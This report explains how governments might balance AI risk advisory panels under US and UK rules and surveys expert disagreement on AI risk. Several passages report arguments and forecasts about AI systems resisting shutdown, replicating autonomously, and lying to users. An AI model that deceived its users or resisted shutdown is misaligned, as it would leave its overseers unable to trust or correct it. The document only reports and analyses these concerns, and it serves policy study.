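# How to compose government AI risk advisory panels when experts deeply disagree

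## What government advisory panels do

Governments appoint panels of outside experts to advise them on the risks of artificial intelligence. A panel has perhaps fifteen seats, and the people best qualified to fill them disagree about which risks are real. Some worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death or permanently escape human control. Others consider that speculation and want the government to deal with present-day risks, meaning the harm AI already does through discrimination, fraud, unsafe products or lost work. Many candidates take both seriously but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Fifteen people cannot represent every position, so the official who picks them also decides, knowingly or not, which disagreements the panel will contain.

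In this report, an advisory panel is a group that includes people from outside government and gives advice the government is normally free to reject. It may be called a committee, council, commission, board or task force. Most federal panels in the United States come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs how agencies create and run them and requires a "fairly balanced" membership. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner 2024), reports 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Congress had ordered 58% of them by statute and presidents 3%; agencies set up the rest at their own discretion or with permission from Congress. The median size among 896 committees from fiscal year 2020 was 16 members, so the official with fifteen seats has a panel of typical size. Everyone can speak on a panel that size, but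 it can't include every faction in a field.

### From mandate to response

A panel starts with a mandate. US agencies write it into a charter that defines the committee's mission and duties. The agency must file the charter before the committee can meet, and must file it again every two years. In Britain, the mandate is set out in terms of reference, which the sponsoring department usually sets. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) suggests that members get a chance to review them at least every three years.

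The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, is a useful example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) records that Congress provided for the committee in a 2020 law and that the Secretary of Commerce established it in consultation with the heads of other departments. Much of the committee's scope is settled before members are chosen. In a later call for members, NIST listed the subjects the committee advises on, including research, standards, education, the commercial use of AI, economic competitiveness, ethics and security. Neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination is named, though "security" and "ethics" could cover both. NIST added that members might also have to advise on topics from America's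 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, such as infrastructure and international AI diplomacy.

The agency then looks for candidates. FACA does not prescribe a search process, so the agency can simply approach people it knows. For NAIAC, the Commerce Department issued a public notice in the Federal Register, *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021). Anyone may nominate a candidate, including themselves, with a letter describing what NIST calls the candidate's field of eminence. British practice adds a step in which the chair, the secretariat and the department's chief scientific adviser agree on the expertise they need before anyone makes an appointment. This step probably matters, because a list written in advance is harder to tailor to a favoured candidate.

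Vetting should establish what each candidate stands to gain and what they already think. Agencies have been much better at asking about the first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined nine departments and agencies in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). Only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently gathered enough information to judge the views of candidates who would serve in an individual capacity, and used it to balance its committees. Many of the others did not systematically collect information such as candidates' earlier public statements on the matter under review. Agencies may have improved since then, but the failure would be easy to repeat with AI. An agency that reads only CVs could appoint fifteen professors of machine learning without noticing that fourteen of them hold the same opinion about catastrophic risk.

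The head of the agency usually makes the final decision on appointments, unless a statute or the president has given that power to someone else. NAIAC's first 27 members joined in 2022. The U.S. Department of Commerce described them as experts nominated by the public from academia, industry, non-profits and civil society. Those categories describe where members work, which is little guide to their views on the risks, since a single university or company can employ people on every side of the argument.

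A federal official approves a US committee's agendas and must attend every meeting. The agency announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and the public can attend unless an exemption applies, such as to protect trade secrets. The Federal Register's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2022) announced a two-day meeting in October 2022, at which members were to discuss how to turn their input into "actionable recommendations".

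Much of the drafting can happen outside the full committee. FACA does not cover a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, and members may meet privately to gather information or write position papers for the full committee. Balancing the full committee therefore achieves little if a lopsided subcommittee writes the draft.

Panels usually produce a report. FACA does not require one, but a committee's founding statute may. NAIAC, for example, had to deliver its first within a year and must deliver another at least every three years, to the president and a long list of congressional committees. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that when a presidential advisory committee publishes recommendations, the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he proposes to do nothing. No similar statutory duty applies to committees established by other means. British ministers face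 a softer but broader expectation. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), they should explain publicly why a policy departs from scientific advice, and should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice.

### In what capacity members sit

Two people with identical CVs can hold quite different jobs on the same panel. An individual-capacity member sits because of personal expertise and speaks only for himself or herself. A representative member speaks for an interest group, such as an industry, a trade union or consumers. (US committees also have ex officio members, who hold a seat by virtue of a federal office.)

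The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes how US rules differ for members who serve as individuals and those who serve as representatives. Individual members usually become "special government employees", temporary staff who work no more than 130 days in any 365. They must give the government their own best judgement, file financial disclosures and comply with conflict-of-interest law. Representatives are expected to be partial, so agencies don't check them for conflicts. Under a Federal Register (2025) notice covering NAIAC and other committees, registered federal lobbyists may not serve in an individual capacity. Members of British scientific committees sit as individuals unless otherwise specified, even if they belong to a stakeholder group.

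GAO found that the departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all panel members as representatives, including people the government had asked for independent judgement. Some scientists were in effect "representing" their own fields of expertise, and nobody checked their finances. The Office of Government Ethics agreed with GAO that such appointments were inappropriate.

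Researchers from the catastrophic-risk and present-day-risk camps should serve on an AI panel as individuals rather than as delegates of their camps, because a belief about what the evidence shows is different from an interest. An employee of an AI company can represent the industry, and the other members will know to discount what they hear accordingly. An advocacy group can have a representative too. A researcher who has concluded that advanced AI may escape human control is there to exercise judgement, which includes changing her mind if a colleague makes a better argument. The official may well want her on the panel because of her view, which is allowed, but she still serves in an individual capacity and makes the disclosures that requires.

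### Assessing evidence and recommending policy

Panels also differ in the kind of advice they are expected to give. Some review studies and report what is known and how certain it is, while others recommend what the government should do. The UK government's code separates advice on "the state of current knowledge" from advice on applying it, and allows a committee to give both. Where a committee offers several options, it should make clear which rest on different interpretations of the evidence, which reflect uncertainty in the evidence itself, and which depend on social, ethical or economic considerations.

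An assessment panel might be asked whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A policy panel might be asked whether developers should need a licence, which depends on the answer to the first question and on a view about costs, liberties and how much risk is tolerable. Suppose two experts both put the chance of some disaster at 1%, but one thinks that is intolerable and the other thinks the benefits justify it. Adding a third technical expert won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the evidence. The official setting up a panel therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement it is supposed to handle. Technical knowledge qualifies a person for an assessment panel, but it counts for less on a policy panel, because the people who would bear the risk or pay for the precautions also have a claim to be heard.

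Many panels do both jobs at once. For example, the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Its working groups review the evidence and draft proposals, and the full committee then deliberates in public and votes. Its criteria are only partly scientific in the narrow sense. According to the IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), members consider benefits and harms alongside values, acceptability, use of resources, equity and feasibility.

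### Why advice that binds nobody still has force

It makes sense to fight over who sits on a panel, even though the government can ignore the panel's advice, because of what happens to that advice afterwards.

Sometimes a law attaches consequences to a panel's advice. ACIP cannot order anyone to do anything, yet KFF's *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States* explains how its recommendations determine who pays for vaccines. Most private insurers must cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient once ACIP has recommended it for routine use and the CDC director has adopted the recommendation. For adults in traditional Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, the committee's recommendation is enough without the director's approval. The Vaccines for Children programme, which supplies free vaccines to children who are uninsured or on Medicaid,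 provides the vaccines on the committee's list. ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* covers state laws that tie the recommendations to rules on school enrolment, insurance and which professionals may give vaccines. If a legislature did the same with AI, for instance by requiring tests of whichever systems a panel lists, choosing the panel's members would be close to choosing regulators.

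Panels also gain influence less formally, when officials defer to them. No statute requires the CDC to publish a childhood immunization schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), the practice developed over the years, with ACIP voting on updates, the director deciding whether to adopt them, and clinicians using the resulting schedule as guidance. Officials who lack the time and training to redo an expert review have good reason to accept it.

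Panels also give ministers political cover. A minister who follows a panel's advice can point to the experts if the decision goes badly, but overruling the panel requires an explanation. British advisers are free to state their advice in public even when it conflicts with government policy, which makes it politically harder to overrule them. GAO observed that governments sometimes create committees specifically because an issue is controversial, as AI risk certainly is. But panels provide this cover only if people outside the government trust them.

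### What membership can change

A panel's membership can affect which questions it asks, what it concludes, and whether outsiders trust it. All three recently changed with unusual speed at the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members in June 2025 and appointed replacements.

The new committee began by changing the questions under review, reopening recommendations its predecessors had treated as settled. It is unclear how much of this was the members' doing, since federal officials approve the agenda and the secretary who chose the members had his own plans for vaccine policy. Still, members plausibly influence which questions a panel takes up, because a mandate doesn't specify every topic and members can choose those they think important. Given the same broad mandate, one AI panel might spend its first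 year on hiring software and another on whether developers could shut down a system that resisted.

The committee's conclusions changed too. In December 2025 the new committee withdrew the universal recommendation that infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and left the choice to parents and clinicians case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). The Commonwealth Fund's *New federal vaccine recommendations introduce ambiguity and could lead coverage headaches* faults the committee for downgrading vaccines this way without new evidence. If that is right, the change in membership explains the change in conclusions. But this is one extreme case. It shows that membership can affect a panel's conclusions, but because every member was replaced at once, it doesn't show what replacing two of fifteen would do.

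After federal officials wrote a January 2026 childhood vaccine schedule without going through the committee, medical societies published their own schedules and some states adopted them. The new committee members are therefore not solely to blame for the loss of trust. In March a federal judge found that Kennedy's selection of members had broken FACA's balance rule, and blocked 13 appointees from serving. By early October the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met again, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). At a medical conference that autumn, one physician advised colleagues to check CDC webpages against other sources, the IDSA Reporter wrote. Another speaker called the societies' substitute guidance "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working federal committee.

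Each of these effects can occur without the others. A lone member who worries about catastrophic risk may lose every vote on an AI panel, and its conclusions will then be much the same as without her. She may still get a question onto the agenda that nobody else would have raised, and people who share her worry may read the report more charitably because she took part. They may instead decide that she was included for show, a risk the official takes by giving a camp one seat out of fifteen.

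## What AI experts disagree about

An official who gives each camp a seat needs to know what the camps disagree about. Suppose two candidates for the panel disagree about whether to spend a budget on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities or on enforcing discrimination law against companies that use hiring software. They might disagree about facts and forecasts: how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether people will be able to control it. They might disagree about what counts as evidence, because one finds a careful theoretical argument persuasive and the other wants observed cases. Their values might differ, so that one would accept a small but certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of disaster and the other wouldn't. Or they might agree on all of this and still have different priorities, because one thinks somebody else is already handling the problem the other wants to fund.

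Better evidence can settle some disagreements about facts but not disagreements about values, like the one between the two experts who agreed on a 1% risk. Most arguments about AI mix facts, evidence, values and priorities, so it helps to hear the main positions before breaking them into these parts.

### The main positions

People who put catastrophic risk first point out that the leading AI companies aim to build systems more capable than humans at nearly everything. They argue that such a system would be more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it kept running, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals. Because a failure might leave nobody able to correct it, waiting for conclusive evidence could mean acting too late. *An International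 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that to avoid extinction, all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate to halt the race to superintelligence. It also notes that Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, spoke in 2023 of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%.

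People who put present-day risks first reply that AI already harms identifiable people, disproportionately those with little power to object. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls their objection to the other side the "distraction argument". They argue that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable future disasters isn't available for injuries that have already occurred. The people injured must then wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risk, which may never happen. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* name discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the problems that lose out.

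AI safety and AI ethics researchers also explain failures differently. Safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified goal, which better engineering might fix. Ethics researchers are more likely to see an institution automating an old injustice, and to ask whose goals the system was serving. Some engineers respond that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

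Roytburg and Miller refuse to choose between safety and justice, since they think a safe system has to be just and a just one has to be controllable. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform humans, arguing that it tends to concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite". That worry doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because power can concentrate gradually, starting now, until nobody can reverse it.

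Others think both camps believe too much of what they hear about AI. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) complained that the media and some researchers credited AI systems, without good grounds, with understanding and general reasoning. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects objections to the scientific standing of claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people in all areas. The 2024 paper's judgement of what AI can do now looks badly out of date. The objection to AGI as a concept has held up better, since researchers who survey experts about AGI still define it in quite different ways.

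In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity is, and that utopians and doomsayers both go wrong by treating it like a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) sorts opinion along two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Many AI chief executives take the technology seriously and neglect the bottlenecks. The three note with some surprise that the same is true of some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to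 fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they would also ask how to make trials faster. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they see alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) as only one defence among many, and call society's resilience the most neglected. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but want to measure it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Much of their disagreement with other people is about what would help. An official who ranked candidates by how worried they are would probably class these three as moderates and miss that disagreement.

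### Forecasts of capability and harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's April and May 2026 survey about AGI, defined as a commercial system that can outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065.

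That leaves much room for reasonable disagreement. The question is also awkward because it asks people to predict their peers' opinions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* caught an error involving an earlier, similarly framed question, and the institute revised its report.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have often been too low:

- In the same spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had even closed.
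- For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when language models would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models had already done it.
- Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. It did so in July 2025.

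The pessimists may still be wrong about the danger. The biosecurity experts first put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised this to 1.5% on the assumption that models had gained several abilities, including the ability to reach that virology score. They lowered it to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and the law required screening of synthetic DNA and RNA. Someone can therefore be badly wrong about capability and still be roughly right about risk, or the reverse, depending on what they expect governments and companies to do.

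Experts differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). That range reflects extreme views. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. The lower figure is for outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming that somebody first builds AI able to outperform humans on all tasks.

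Two newer surveys show how much depends on such details. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a LEAP survey from May and June 2026.

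| Survey | Outcome | Period and assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on that scale, from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030, no new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, rapid AI progress | 1% (median expert) |
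| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2100, slow progress / rapid progress | 2% / 10% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |

The surveys behind the 21.5% and 1% estimates define catastrophe differently, so the gap need not mean that one recruited alarmists and the other sceptics. Saeri and colleagues count a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, while the Forecasting Research Institute classes it as "smaller-scale" harm and sets its threshold for catastrophe at ten per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people. An official comparing candidates' estimates should check that they all refer to the same outcome.

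The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times higher if AI advances rapidly by 2030 than if it advances slowly. Two panellists who gave 2% and 10% might therefore agree entirely about how dangerous each scenario would be and differ only about how fast AI will advance, which they could check against events every year.

### Theory, demonstration and the 2023 collaboration

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes the danger seriously, concedes that estimates rest heavily on theory, expert judgement and reasoning about things that have never happened, and that there is no standard method for producing them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why one number can mislead. You know that one of the die's six faces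 has a star, and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, four in six is reasonable too. Two experts with the same knowledge could give those two answers, and averaging them would combine answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out what would change people's minds. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group were domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and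 has increasingly focused on AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The concerned and sceptical participants hardly converged. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Many participants who changed their estimates did not credit the discussion for the change.

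The groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that events would settle, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change their views the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

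Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen next: how long AI would take to get far beyond humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

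Part of the disagreement was about evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have shifted their views. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, often died out when humans arrived. The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't show how common either outlook is. But they were motivated and still disagreed after weeks of discussion, so fifteen busy panellists are unlikely to reach agreement in a few meetings.

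Demonstrations may not resolve the disagreement either. Prospect magazine quotes a forecaster who expects rapid progress as saying "We're catching our AIs lying" when neither their instructions nor their training aims called for it. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) accepts that AI systems pose risks but denies that they are going rogue. Two panellists could read the same transcript of a model deceiving its user and disagree about whether it shows a hidden goal or a malfunction.

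### Values and priorities

Even if panel members agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, they could still disagree about how much weight to give it. A 0.1% chance of killing 800 million people equals 800,000 expected deaths. Some members would treat that the same as 800,000 certain deaths. Others would say that a government owes more to the people its own systems are wronging now, or that nobody should stake so much on such a shaky probability. That last objection is really about evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk. Any answer depends on the planner's attitude to risk and how much weight future people get.

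Caution also has downsides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes among the possible gains from rapid progress over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A panel member who wants to slow AI down has to weigh those lives against the ones a slower pace might save.

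Value judgements can also affect what looks like measurement. To put 24 different risks on one scale, Saeri and colleagues had to decide how much damage to democracy is as bad as a given number of deaths. They acknowledge that their levels may not match. For example, "authoritarian lock-in" is in the same band as a million deaths but may belong closer to 100 million. A panel that adopted a scale like this would also adopt its trade-offs, probably without voting on them.

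People who agree on how severe each risk is can still disagree about which to spend money on first. When Saeri and colleagues asked participants to pick the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% picked. Centralisation of power followed at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. Priorities also depend on which remedies work and what they cost, which the study didn't cover. An expert could consider loss of control the worst risk and still spend this year's budget on discrimination, because regulators already know how to enforce laws against it.

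### How separate the camps are

In public, the debate can look like a fight between factions. *AI Risks* (2023) described groups that attacked one another in letters and essays, or more often promoted their own views without acknowledging any others. Roytburg and Miller looked for the same split in research by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics communities.

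That makes the camps look separate, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Neither figure is a clean measure of belief. A single paper with keywords from both lists is enough to make an author "mixed", which exaggerates the overlap. But the method also creates some of the separation, because co-authors share papers and the papers determine their labels. The study does show fairly clearly that researchers in the two camps mostly work with different people.

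Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster tend to see AI as a controllable tool, think that catastrophic risks are overstated and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Those in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers gave the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" an average rating of 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while industry professionals gave it 3.57.

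But the answers overlap more than the clusters suggest. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think that the loudest warnings go too far and still want people working on the problem. Such a person might be very useful on a panel, but an official looking for one delegate from each side could easily overlook them.

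Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned knew the least about safety concepts. He takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry may have come first. The 2023 sceptics could explain the other side's arguments and still weren't persuaded, which suggests that explanation alone won't change sceptics' minds.

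Saeri and colleagues' results also suggest that catastrophic and present-day risks overlap. Participants judged that five risks would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards. These included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, but also environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, which people usually class as present-day risks. This is partly because the study defined catastrophe broadly. But a harm can be both catastrophic and present-day, since the first term describes its size and the second its timing.

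### Who is missing

The results of all these surveys depend on who chose to answer. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from about 10%. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme that he also belonged to. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% led to a completed survey. They also let people nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Of their participants, 79% came from Europe or North America and 68% were men.

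The definition of an expert also excludes people. To take part in the Delphi study, people needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The participants judged that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to AI's harms, but a worker could not qualify by having been rejected by hiring software. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Nurses, trade unionists and discrimination lawyers have no category of their own, though some of them may know more than most economists about how AI fails in practice.

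LEAP surveys the public separately. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. But the public was also less likely to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, with 42.0% expecting this compared with 57.5% of experts.

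## Legal requirements for balanced membership

In the United States, the main constraint on a panel's membership is one clause of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), now in title 5 of the U.S. Code. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in two respects: the points of view its members bring and the work the committee has to do, which the Act calls its "functions". No law specifies how many seats on an AI panel should go to nurses or to people who fear a catastrophe.

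The balanced-membership clause, 5 U.S.C. § 1004(b)(2), is one of several instructions to Congress on what to include in any bill that creates an advisory committee. The next subsection requires the president and agency heads to follow the same instructions, where they apply, when they create committees themselves. Congress called these legal duties "guidelines", a weaker term than "requirements", and judges disagree about whether courts can enforce the balanced-membership clause.

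A panel can pass the test for balanced points of view and fail the one for balanced functions, or the reverse. The statute that created NAIAC gives that committee 13 subjects to advise on, including progress toward AGI, the effects of AI on workers, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. Fifteen AGI researchers who disagreed strongly about catastrophic risk would bring many points of view but have little to offer on employment or liability. A panel with the right mix of professions could advise on all 13 subjects even if its members agreed on every important question.

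A companion clause, § 1004(b)(3), requires that a committee's advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest" and that it come from the committee's own independent judgement. Stuessy and Marchsteiner trace this concern about influence to a Senate committee, which warned in 1972 that without public scrutiny "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers.

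Congress didn't define when an appointing official "inappropriately" influences a panel's advice. An official who appoints a researcher because he likes her opinions has influenced that advice before the panel's first meeting. He can also dismiss her at will unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The balance rule makes it harder for him to determine the panel's advice through his appointments, because he has to include people he disagrees with.

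### What agencies must do now

The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, turns these clauses into a procedure through a regulation that it reissued in full in December 2025. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025). The section on balance, 41 CFR § 102-3.60, formally covers only discretionary committees, which agencies choose to set up. For other committees, Congress or the president may already have decided who the members are, but the agency must still apply FACA's balance rule to any seats it controls.

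To justify the committee, the agency's head first approves a written "public interest determination", which goes to GSA and the White House budget office. The determination covers the expected costs, explains why the government can't get the advice more cheaply elsewhere, and gives the criteria for choosing a fairly balanced membership with the necessary expertise. GSA's *Preparing Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, guidance last updated in March 2026, also has the agency cite "the specific administration priority being met". An agency might struggle to do so if it wanted advice on an AI risk that the White House considered overblown.

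Next, the agency considers what the committee might recommend and whom those recommendations would affect or interest. It then decides which kinds of expertise and which perspectives the committee needs. If the work is technical, some members should have relevant qualifications or experience. The agency then conducts "broad outreach" to find candidates. These steps are all worded as things agencies "should" do, which leaves considerable room to do them poorly.

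The regulation's procedure suits present-day AI risks much better than catastrophic ones. The recommendations of a panel on AI in hiring would affect job applicants, employers and software vendors, and an agency can find people from each group without much trouble. The recommendations of a panel on losing control of advanced AI would affect everyone alive, and arguably people not yet born, so a list of affected groups would hardly narrow the choice of members. For that panel, the agency needs a list of the positions that informed people hold, and the regulation gives it almost no help in drawing one up.

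Finally, the agency publishes its determination in the Federal Register at least seven days before it files the committee's charter. Outsiders can therefore read the selection criteria, though the regulation gives nobody a right to sue over them. A person who thinks the panel is lopsided has to rely on the statute instead. (The December rewrite also cut the minimum public notice of a committee meeting from 15 days to seven.)

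### Membership balance plans

Until December 2025, an agency creating a discretionary committee also had to write a membership balance plan, a document stating which expertise and viewpoints the committee needed and how the agency would find them. GSA's 2026 guidance confirms that agencies no longer have to, although the balance requirement itself still stands. The regulation has gone through three versions:

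| | 2001 rule | April 2024 rule | December 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to consider | A cross-section of people "directly affected, interested, and qualified" | Affected or interested groups, including people with relevant lived experience | Affected or interested groups, as appropriate |
| Outreach | No specific duty | Broad, by a variety of methods, reaching underserved communities where appropriate | Broad |
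| Written balance plan | Required | Required | Not required |

*Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025) announced that GSA would rewrite the 2024 version, which was just under a year old. GSA replaced it in *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), which also changed the rules on government aircraft, mail and portable heaters. GSA did not invite public comment first because, it said, the rules concerned agency management and public property. It counted the time staff had spent on targeted outreach to potential committee members among the savings. GSA's administrator ratified the rule a month later, and GSA (2026) published the ratification "out of an abundance of caution".

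The old plans are still worth a look, partly because nothing stops an agency from writing one voluntarily. GSA's *Preparing Membership Balance Plans*, the guidance in force from October 2024, asked for the committee's name, legal authority and objectives, and then for the substance:

- how the agency would identify the points of view the committee needed, what it had concluded, and, if it wished, roughly how many members should come from each category;
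- how it would reach people likely to hold those views;
- which officials, by job title, would propose candidates and which would confirm that the result was balanced;
- why it was appointing someone as an individual or as a representative;
- how it would fill vacancies, since a seat left empty can unbalance a committee too;
- whether subcommittees subject to FACA would follow the same process.

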